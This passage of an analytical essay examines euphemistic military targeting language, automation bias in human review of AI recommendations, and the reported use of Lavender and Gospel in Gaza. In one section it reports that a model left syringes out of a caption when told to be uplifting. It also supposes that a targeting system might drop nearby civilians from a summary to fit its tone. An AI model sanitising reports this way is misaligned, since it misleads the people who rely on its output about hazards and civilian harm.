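"Prosecute" is a standard term in allied doctrine. The Australian Defence Force, in *ADDP 3.14 Targeting*, writes of "prosecuting planned targets". NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) requires planners to take precautions in "any target prosecution" to avoid or minimise "incidental loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects". This shows that a military document can use technical language for an attack and still describe the harm to civilians plainly. The United States rejected the paragraph on a legal point about which principle the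 duty comes from, and used the term "collateral damage" in its explanation.

The definition of "target" also varies. In a later edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, a target may be an area, structure, object, "person, or group of people". The United States recorded a reservation there too, because it defines a target as "an entity or object" that performs a function for the threat. This definition still includes people. Motherboard reported that American target standards list individuals as one of five target types, beside facilities, equipment, organisations and virtual targets. But a reader of the US definition has to know that "entity" can mean a human being. The US Department of Defense also uses "entity" for the places it protects, such as hospitals, which it calls "no-strike entities".

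"Neutralise" is a technical military term as well as a polite word for "kill". The US Army's *FM 6-20-10*, an older targeting manual, groups it with "harass", "suppress" and "destroy" as terms for how much damage an attack should do or how long the effect should last. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) lists "kill" and "neutralize" separately, and explains that the ordinary dictionary meaning often applies to both. The word can hide harm because planners can use it equally well for an unattended radar and for a room full of people.

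"Nomination", which in ordinary English often means putting someone forward for a prize, is also a specific step in the process. Under the US Army procedure in the same manual, one office collects nominations from different headquarters, removes duplicates and produces a ranked list.

The Village Voice's *Greater Vocabulary for Greater World Power!* reprints the official American definition of "collateral damage", which it dates to January 2002. The definition covers unintentional or incidental "injury or damage to persons or objects" that would not be lawful targets, but does not use the word "death". It also includes the proportionality rule, under which such damage is lawful unless it is excessive, so the definition of a term used for civilian deaths also sets out when killing civilians is allowed.

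These terms appear together in a sample target sheet from a presentation on targeting (Van Hoofstat, 2017). The target is a headquarters with a nine-digit number, the weapon is a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb, and the "desired effect" is "neutralize". The intent is to reduce an armed group's ability to attack "the Civ population in Tripoli". The collateral damage entry reads "5 (D:250, N:12)", and the last line is "Night time attack only". Level 5 means that staff have estimated casualties, and the letters and numbers appear to mean 250 casualties by day and 12 by night.

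If that reading is right, the estimate worked as intended, because the planners chose the hour at which the bomb would harm about 12 people instead of 250. A trained reader would understand this immediately. But the sheet describes the people the strike would protect as the population of a city, and the people it would kill or injure as "N:12".

### What the experiments found

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2022; first published 2021) reports four studies with 1,906 US residents that tested whether mild words change moral judgement. Participants read short statements that described actions with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. In one pair, quoted in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021), Emily works at "a meat processing plant" or at "a slaughterhouse". In two studies, participants rated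 how far they agreed with the action and how true or deceptive the statement was. In another, they judged the speaker. In the last, some also received a factual account of what had happened.

People judged the actions more favourably when they were described with an agreeable term. Detailed descriptions weakened this effect but did not remove it. Participants also considered both versions largely truthful, and trusted speakers who used either kind of term more than they trusted liars. Euphemism would therefore be hard to catch in a review, because a reviewer who asks whether the summary is honest will usually conclude that it is. The detail in a target folder may make reviewers less susceptible to euphemism, but those who read only a one-line summary are in the same position as the participants who received no details.

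*The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) extended the work to eight experiments with 4,828 people. In the experiments on American politics, Democrats and Republicans rated speakers who used their own side's loaded terms as more trustworthy and open-minded than speakers who described the same events neutrally. Military staff may not behave like political partisans, but the result fits Cohn's experience that experts took plain speech as a sign of ignorance.

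Across the studies in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2025), 3,081 people judged cases of workplace bribery and fraud described with either a euphemism or a direct term. The euphemisms made the offences seem less serious, which reduced the wish to punish the offenders. When the researchers explained the euphemisms in direct terms, the effect shrank, but people still did not adjust their judgements enough. If this carries over to strike proposals, explaining "collateral damage" in a note would help less than writing "civilian deaths" in the first place.

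A small experiment in Moscow gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, had 38 people read 40 short stories in three versions each and rate how badly someone had broken a norm, from 0 to 5. In one story, a doctor asks a blood donor about HIV, and the donor decides either to "lie" or to "conceal" the answer. The average ratings were:

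| Wording | Average severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Direct | 4.09 |
| Euphemism | 3.61 |
| Neutral story with no violation | 0.74 |

The difference of 0.48 points is about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which is large by psychology's usual standards. But it is only about a seventh of the gap between the direct and harmless versions, so participants still recognised the euphemised acts as wrong. People who enjoy thinking hard were no less affected, although a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected with only 38 participants. Brain activity differed mostly from about 0.45 to 0.65 seconds after the key word. Gorodnicheva and colleagues take this as a sign that euphemisms affect how people evaluate an event more than how they first recognise the word.

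The two terms in word pairs like these don't always describe the same act. A donor who conceals an infection may only have stayed silent, which is different from lying. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from readers reasonably imagining a milder act. Walker and colleagues also compared agreeable terms with disagreeable ones, so a harsh word like "torture" could have made judgements harsher as much as a soft word made them milder.

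These experiments all tested observers judging what someone else had done, not officers deciding whether to approve a strike. The effect might be weaker for officers, because they know what "collateral damage" means, have legal duties and will share responsibility for the result. Habit and time pressure might make it stronger. Not every change of wording matters. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), describing recommendation systems in human-like terms made no meaningful difference to most of the opinions measured, including how much responsibility people assigned to the AI or its developers.

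### How the language gets into AI output

No published experiment appears to have compared how often reviewers approve the same AI recommendation when it is worded euphemistically and when it is worded plainly. The reasons for concern come from the experiments above and from what developers know about word choice in language models.

A language model learns from existing text, and text about air strikes often uses terms like "neutralised" and "collateral damage". When a request looks like a military briefing, the model is likely to use the vocabulary of military briefings, even if nobody intends it to.

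Document formats also encourage euphemism. A model filling in a sheet like Van Hoofstat's must complete the "desired effect" field, where the expected answer is a word like "neutralize". The sheet has no obvious place to record who lives next door unless somebody adds a field for it. The US Army's *Operational Terms* advises commanders and staff to use it as their dictionary when they send instructions to subordinate units, so a company that builds drafting software for the army has good reason to make its model use the standard terms.

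Instructions about tone can lead a model to leave out a hazard, not just soften the wording. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to caption a picture of used syringes. With no instruction about tone, it described a cluttered outdoor area with bottles, syringes and scattered trash. When told to be positive and uplifting where possible, it left out the syringes and invited readers to help keep their communities "clean and green". Herlihy and colleagues, who work at the image-sharing company Pinterest, call this sanitisation. They warn that automated safety checks may miss it, because nothing in the caption is objectionable by itself. A checker would have to compare the caption with the picture.

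This example comes from an old model and doesn't establish how often sanitisation happens. No one would tell a targeting system to be uplifting, but a developer might well ask for a concise, professional tone, and the model could leave out the family next door because that detail doesn't suit the tone. A commander who reads only the summary would then miss this, like the checker who reads only the caption.

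AI has also brought its own technical vocabulary into these documents. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical analysis, argues that technical terms can make the output of automated systems seem more objective than it is, which encourages people to defer to it and obscures the human decisions behind it. On a strike proposal, for example, "high-confidence target" would sound like a measurement, even though somebody decided how much confidence counts as high.

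### The case for technical language

Armed forces have good reasons for a special vocabulary. The US Department of Defense's dictionary contains more than 2,500 terms, and its stated purpose is to help the department, other agencies and allies understand each other. It exists to prevent confusion like the disagreement between NATO and the United States over "target". A misunderstood order can also kill people. If a commander wants a radar out of action for an hour and the crew thinks the order is to destroy it, they may choose a larger bomb. Replacing "neutralise" with "attack" would lose the distinction between disabling the radar temporarily and destroying it.

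This argument justifies precise terms for what should happen to the target, but it doesn't justify vagueness about what will happen to the people nearby. An order can include both the term "neutralise" and the estimate that the strike will probably kill eight civilians, and including the estimate makes the order more precise.

Speed only partly justifies these terms, because some are longer than the plain words they replace. "Collateral damage" is longer than "dead civilians", "neutralise" is longer than "kill", and "prosecute" is longer than "bomb". Abbreviations save time, and so do terms that set off an agreed procedure. For example, staff who hear "collateral damage" know which estimate to make. But they could follow the same procedure and still write the result as "12 civilians killed or injured".

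The remaining argument for euphemism and technical language is that they help reviewers stay calm. Someone who reviews dozens of strikes a day can't picture every death in full and keep working, and a horrified reviewer may decide badly. In Milgram's experiments, seeing pain made people less willing to follow a cruel order, but the same distress could lead an officer to refuse a strike that would save more people than it killed. Cohn's experience suggests a danger in staying calm, since she lost her awareness of the victims along with her fear. An officer who has lost that awareness will find it hard to judge, as the law requires, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

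Plain language can describe killing without being gruesome. When Cohn imagined how a strategist might describe a nuclear strike without euphemism, she wrote of the "immediate mass murder of 10 million women, men, and children". "Murder" is a moral judgment, and a reviewer could fairly object to seeing it on a form. "This strike will probably kill eight civilians" states the expected deaths and lets the reader judge them. (A later section discusses rules that would require such wording.) It is unclear whether officers could read hundreds of such sentences and stay steady, but the wording seems mild enough to try.

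### "Human in the loop" as a reassuring label

People can use the phrase "human in the loop" like a euphemism, though it isn't strictly one because it doesn't name a harm. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare it to greenwashing, in which companies use language to make their products look kinder to the environment than they are. They argue that the phrase makes an AI system sound safe without any account of what the human does.

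Their argument depends on two meanings of "loop". In early research on remotely operated machines, sensors sent information to a controller, and the controller sent instructions back to the machine. A human in that loop could change what the machine did. But when a colleague promises to "keep you in the loop", you expect to hear what is happening, not normally to do anything about it. Someone who hears that a targeting system has a human in the loop may imagine a person who can change what the system does, when that person's role is closer to being kept informed.

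Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that deployed decision systems contain no real loop, because the outcome doesn't usually return to the sources of the information. This describes an insurer's software better than targeting, where users of the Maven Smart System see a strike's effects on the same sensor feeds that supplied the information. That objection doesn't affect their main complaint, that the phrase reassures people without evidence. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks where the AI outperformed the people, so better software may not make the human check more valuable.

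Organisations can also benefit from the label. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in European data law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation that adds a person to the process may avoid those protections, even if that person changes very little.

They suggest finding out who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions covers none of these points and doesn't specify which decisions count as critical.

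## Why reviewers accept what the system recommends

A reviewer who has a plainly worded proposal, enough time and real authority to refuse may still approve a strike on the wrong building. A common reason is automation bias, or excessive reliance on automated recommendations. Some reliance can be justified. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that more human control is not always safer, using the example of a US Navy F/A-18 launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The pilot should keep their hands off the control stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the angle of the climb more reliably than even elite pilots do. But a targeting system's task is less predictable than the flight computer's, and its mistakes may not be discovered until after the strike, if at all.

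### How a recommendation replaces the search for evidence

Automation bias begins with how people look for evidence. Without software, an analyst who wants to know whether a truck carries missiles has to compare images, read reports and ask colleagues, but software puts an answer on the screen before that work starts. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on the use of language models in medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information" or to think hard about the information they have.

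Reviewers then rely on the recommendation instead of searching for information themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, cites Mosier and colleagues' formal definition of this behavior, in which people use the automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as "the system is usually right, so this is probably a missile truck". People have little reason to give up the shortcut because it saves effort and usually leads to the right answer.

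When the shortcut fails, the reviewer makes one of two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing something, such as a clinic next to the warehouse, because the software didn't flag it. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, such as a label identifying a water tanker as a missile launcher.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants used software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. They missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. But when the alerts were right, prescribing errors fell sharply, so removing the software would have been a poor remedy. Harder tasks and interruptions did not increase automation bias, which surprised the researchers.

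Trained professionals also accept wrong recommendations. In a study that *Black Box Warning* reviews, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, the error led to unnecessary drug treatment.

People may trust a machine even against strong evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the British Post Office relied on faulty accounting software, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers for embezzlement. The Post Office trusted the software even though this meant believing that hundreds of its managers had become thieves. A researcher quoted in the paper calls the scandal a failure of management. This is a useful caution, because an institution may have reasons for trusting its software that are separate from its staff's habits of mind.

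### Why better software can be harder to check

People tend to catch a smaller share of a system's errors when the system is consistently accurate. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Reviewers probably accept recommendations partly because checking rarely finds a mistake. A careful reviewer who sees 100 recommendations a week will regularly find mistakes if ten of them are wrong. But if only one in a thousand is wrong, the reviewer may check everything for ten weeks to find a single mistake, and the effort will look wasted. Encountering errors seems to make people check more. *Check the box!*, a study of software for selecting job applicants, cites research in which people who had encountered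 system errors in training checked more afterwards.

The errors that remain may also be harder to see, because developers can most easily find and fix the obvious ones. Kahn and colleagues point out that current AI often fails by producing something plausible but false. A reviewer would notice a label that put a missile launcher in the middle of a lake, but might miss one that wrongly put it in a factory yard.

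After a test drive in 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that Autopilot's good performance had made him so comfortable that he drove past exits while busy with emails and calls. A few weeks later, another driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, that driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

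A more accurate system can be safer even if it has a lower catch rate, the share of bad recommendations that human review stops. In a hypothetical example, an old system makes 100 bad recommendations in every 1,000 and reviewers stop 50, so the other 50 lead to action. A new system makes only 10 in every 1,000 and reviewers stop one, so 9 lead to action. Fewer bad recommendations lead to action, although the catch rate has dropped from 50 to 10 per cent. The danger is that the institution continues to assume that human review stops half of all bad recommendations.

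Bad software can also lead people to approve things automatically. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Operators had to press the P key to continue, and some did so dozens or hundreds of times a day. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators kept pressing P when the machine did malfunction, and one who approved every restart unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

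### Algorithm aversion and the Vincennes

The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an automated recommendation that should have been followed. If software correctly warns that a building is a school and the reviewer overrules it, the children are in the same danger as if the software had missed the school.

The usual military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

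The official inquiry supports only part of that account. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and had collected accurate data. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The airliner's first designation was "unidentified assumed hostile". The crew therefore had accurate data, but Aegis had made no correct recommendation for them to reject.

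The misidentification began with a radio signal. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to a ship's queries, and an operator on the Vincennes picked up a military reply soon after the airliner took off. It probably came from a military plane on the ground, because the Iranian air force also used the airliner's departure airfield. The operator announced an F-14 fighter. A sailor who relayed aircraft data then kept reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people reject data that don't fit the scenario they expect.

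The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed these reports on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the true altitude. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues. The captain's large screen could not show altitude in real time. Much of the failure therefore came from misplaced trust in people, and a poor display made it worse.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, adds two details that suggest too much reliance on the machine. The captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending. The answer was true, but the computer had reassigned that number to a distant US Navy jet. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had correctly concluded that the plane was an airliner, but he assumed that the Aegis ship had better information and kept his conclusion to himself.

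Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe thought the altitude report probably had not settled the captain's decision, while General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the incident as an example of bias against automation, and contrast it with the US Army's Patriot missile system, where they find a bias towards the machine. The Vincennes incident shows that people can disregard accurate data from a machine, but it is a weaker example of algorithm aversion in the strict sense. The frigate captain's silence was closer to automation bias.

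### Random advice about whom to kill

The two failures are easier to separate in an experiment than in an accident, because the experimenter can decide when the advice is wrong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play the operator of an armed drone for 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one at a time, for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant decided which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence.

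A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant decided again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with the participant's first answer in half the rounds, whether or not that answer was correct. Participants did not know this, and they never learned whether their answers were correct. To make the task feel serious, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

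| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

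When the robot disagreed with them, people in the second experiment were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer and felt about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The added confidence had no basis, because the robot's agreement carried no information. A commander who hears that an analyst and the software reached the same conclusion could be reassured in the same way.

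In the second experiment, people changed their identification about as often when they disagreed with a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text (65.1 per cent of disagreements) as when they disagreed with a talking humanoid (67.9 per cent). Participants were somewhat less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they resisted bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire.

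Giving way to an adviser can be reasonable. Suppose you are right with probability *p*, the adviser is right with probability *q*, and you judge independently. If you disagree on a question with two possible answers, the adviser is more likely to be right whenever *q* is greater than *p*. With *p* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.8, the adviser is right in about 63 per cent of disagreements:

- The adviser is right and you are wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
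- You are right and the adviser is wrong: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- The adviser's share: 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

The participants wrongly believed that the robot was the better judge. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although it had told them that it could be wrong. They got no feedback, so they had no good way to correct that belief. The experiment therefore tests what people assume about a machine whose record they don't know. An officer who has worked with a system for months would have more evidence of its accuracy, at least if told how earlier strikes turned out.

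### Cadets and aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. The cadets could check the answer themselves from the wing's taper and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier and five harder rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received an identification from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The message described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was correct or incorrect at random.

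The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university, so that they resembled the cadets. The main comparison covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything needed to check that advice.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 per cent for the public (143 of 1,592). Both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public.

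The first pair of figures understates how often wrong advice misled people. The totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. After adjusting for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, they estimated an error rate of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The unadjusted rates are similar if the advice was wrong in half the rounds, since the cadets then made 20 errors in about 258 rounds (7.8 per cent) and the public made 143 in about 796 (18.0 per cent).

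The figures for rejecting correct advice should be treated with more caution. The cadets would have received correct AI advice in about 258 of the easier rounds, and the published counts treat 229 of those, nearly nine in ten, as algorithm aversion. That rate is hard to believe. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those who were already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Their finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias is therefore uncertain.

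The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Cadets knew more about AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public barely responded to this information. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. The cadets' response was sensible, but the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others in the experiment. A false assurance about testing could therefore mislead careful officers more than careless ones.

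West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they don't claim to have proved it. However, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted errors in the regression. The advantage could also reflect how the academy selects its students, which cadets chose to take part (fewer than half of those invited did), or the spread of chatbots in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The regression adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

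### Why the results differ

Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' research deferred to the AI in about 60 per cent or more of disagreements, while the West Point cadets followed less than 10 per cent of wrong recommendations. Military training can't explain most of this gap, because members of the public in the same comparison as the cadets followed only 18 per cent of wrong recommendations.

Part of the gap comes from which rounds were counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted only those in which the robot disagreed with the participant. The 870 rounds in the West Point regression appear to include some in which the advice matched a first answer that was already wrong, so the participant had no correct answer to abandon. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the share of people who abandoned a correct answer when the AI contradicted it would be about 35 per cent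 for the public (18.2 ÷ 0.52) and 11 per cent for the cadets (8.3 ÷ 0.77). These rough estimates suggest that a large difference remains.

Whether people could check the evidence best explains the rest. In the drone task, the symbol had vanished and participants had only their memory of a brief glimpse, while in the aircraft task they could compare visible shapes with a guide. The drone results fit this explanation, since in the first experiment people who changed their identification after a disagreement had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Neither study tested the explanation directly by varying only how much evidence people could check.

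The robot could also restate its disagreement before the decision to fire, which put more pressure on participants than the short written message the cadets read. Nobody's life depended on either task. Real stakes might make officers check more carefully, or stress might make them rely on the machine more. Holbrook and colleagues designed their task to feel grave rather than to resemble real targeting, and they call for studies with military personnel.

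In real targeting, an analyst who sees a label on a truck can also look at the truck, much as the cadets could look at a wing. A commander who reads a briefing about who is inside a building usually can't see the people, and so is closer to Holbrook's participants. Wrong recommendations may therefore be most persuasive at the end of the chain, where people have the most authority to stop a strike.

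Both experiments studied wrong recommendations in tasks where each round had a correct answer. No participant had to weigh an accurate estimate of civilian deaths against the value of a target. So we can't tell from these results whether a reviewer who reads that a strike will probably kill eight civilians would accept the system's recommendation instead of deciding whether the target is worth those deaths. The earlier experiment in which cadets received moral advice comes closer to testing this, but it used an imaginary war with millions of deaths.

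### Losing judgement through habit

The experiments lasted minutes, but officers may use these systems for years. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that habitual deference erodes military judgement, a process they call moral deskilling. They draw on Aristotle, who held that people acquire character by practice and "become just by doing just acts". Practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well, develops in the same way. Officers get better at weighing hard cases by doing it, so those who routinely accept the system's answer lose that practice and form a habit of accepting.

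On this view, the damage can occur even if the system makes better decisions than the officer. It would become visible when the system fails, when an enemy cuts it off, or when a case depends on something its designers did not foresee. But Ringquist and Thompson also write that someone who routinely disregards tools that could improve decisions may lack prudence.

Kahn is more hopeful. She argues that, ideally, machines would take over technical and tactical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether a strike complies with the law of war. Much depends on which skill the officer stops using. A commander who no longer compares a target's value with the expected civilian deaths loses practice at a judgement the law expects commanders to make, whereas a pilot who no longer steers during a catapult launch loses practice at steering. Kahn's argument also works only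 if the armed forces let officers spend the saved time on the larger questions instead of on more targets.

Ringquist and Thompson make a philosophical argument and report no measurements. They describe Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza to show how fast decisions have become, but decline to judge whether the officers there lost any skill. The nearest evidence is about practical skills. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that people who over-rely on automation may be less skilled and unprepared when they have to take over again, citing aviation accidents. In the experiment with the invented disease described earlier, students who knew nothing about the software's accuracy followed its bad advice more often as the task went on. This shows that their reliance grew within a single session, but does not show that their judgement declined.

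A proper test would follow officers for a year or more and compare those who use the software daily with those who seldom do. Both groups would work through cases without the software at the start and end. Moral questions have no agreed correct answers, but researchers could record whether an officer notices a school near the target, asks how old the image is, or proposes waiting.

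## What speed and volume do to human review

Noticing a school near a target, or asking how old an image is, takes time. The number of targets limits how much time a reviewer has:

minutes per review = (reviewers × minutes each one works) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

A hypothetical team of 20 reviewers has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace of the first day of the Iran war. If everyone worked all 24 hours and each target got one review, they would have 28.8 minutes per target (20 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000). If each reviewer worked an eight-hour shift, they would have 9.6 minutes. If two people also had to examine every target separately, each would have 4.8 minutes.

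Another formula gives the number of bad recommendations that the team will probably approve:

expected bad approvals = recommendations × share that are bad × (1 − catch rate)

If 5 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations are bad, 50 of those reach the reviewers. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of them approve 10, while reviewers who catch 30 per cent approve 35, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

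Wrong recommendations and accurate but harmful ones need separate catch rates, because people who are good at spotting an outdated photograph may still pass over a casualty estimate. (A later section explains how to measure catch rates with planted errors.)

### How time affects the catch rate

The catch rate depends partly on the minutes available, so a rise in volume does damage twice. Suppose that a reviewer with *m* minutes catches a share *m* ÷ (*m* + 7.2) of bad recommendations. This curve is invented, and it gives 80 per cent at 28.8 minutes. The same 20 people, working round the clock, would then produce these results:

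| Targets in 24 hours | Minutes for each | Catch rate | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 80% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 14.4 | 67% | 33 |
| 4,000 | 7.2 | 50% | 100 |
| 8,000 | 3.6 | 33% | 267 |

Eight times as many targets lead to about 27 times as many bad approvals. A real curve would have a different shape, but bad approvals will grow faster than the number of targets whenever reviewers catch a smaller share of bad recommendations because they have less time for each one.

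Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower, analytical thinking to explain why hurried reviewers would catch less. Under a deadline, people tend to accept their first, automatic answer before they have analysed it. When thinking fast, they also treat the information in front of them as complete. A reviewer sees the list of targets, but the reasons to doubt one of them may be in a report that nobody has opened. The recommendation also becomes an anchor, meaning that later judgements stay close to it.

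Reviewers can also have an incentive to approve. Approving a recommendation is faster than checking it, and a reviewer who wrongly overrides the system may take the blame personally, while one who goes along with it can blame the software.

This argument comes from general psychology, and Amoroso and colleagues report no experiment that varied how much time people had to review targets. Interruptions made no difference in the prescribing experiment, and the West Point cadets rejected most wrong advice within seconds, which suggests caution about the argument. But the cadets only had to look at a wing, while finding out who lives in a building may take hours. And if the folder contains no recent image, rereading it for longer will not reveal that the building has become a school.

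### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known dispute about rushed review concerns two Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) points analysts to buildings and other structures that may have a military use, while Lavender deals with people.

An anonymous source cited by Amoroso and colleagues said that automation had raised the Israeli army's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. The army announced more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war, about 440 a day, and it attacked roughly 25,000 in just over two months, according to Just Security. That was over four times as many as in Israel's previous wars in Gaza. A former military leader quoted by the NZ Herald described software that searched years of satellite images for signs of a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel, and did a week's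 work in 30 minutes.

The account of reviews lasting seconds comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system learned the characteristics of known militants, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be one. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests clues such a system might use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

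About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. To confirm the identity of suspected junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was a man, often by listening to the target's voice. One officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human".

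A sample like this can establish the average error rate, but not which people on the rest of the list are there by mistake. The voice check could catch only women marked in error. If a militant had given his phone to his son or brother, the voice was male and the strike could go ahead. A reviewer who spent an hour on this check still would not have caught a man marked in error.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing the 37,000 people on the list takes about 206 hours, or a little over ten hours for a team of 20. At 28.8 minutes each, it would take 17,760 hours. If 10 per cent of them were listed by mistake, that would be 3,700 people. The 3,700 figure isn't an estimate of deaths, because the list kept changing and being on it did not mean that a strike took place.

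The army rejects this account. The IDF (2024), in a statement last updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence. Under its rules, an analyst must independently examine the basis for any suggestion from Gospel, a second intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says the tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors.

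Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did in the early weeks of the war, and staff under pressure can ignore rules. The accounts of the software are harder to reconcile. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli colonel described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. He didn't name Lavender in the quoted remarks, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests AI was used more for speed than for accuracy.

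### Who set the pace

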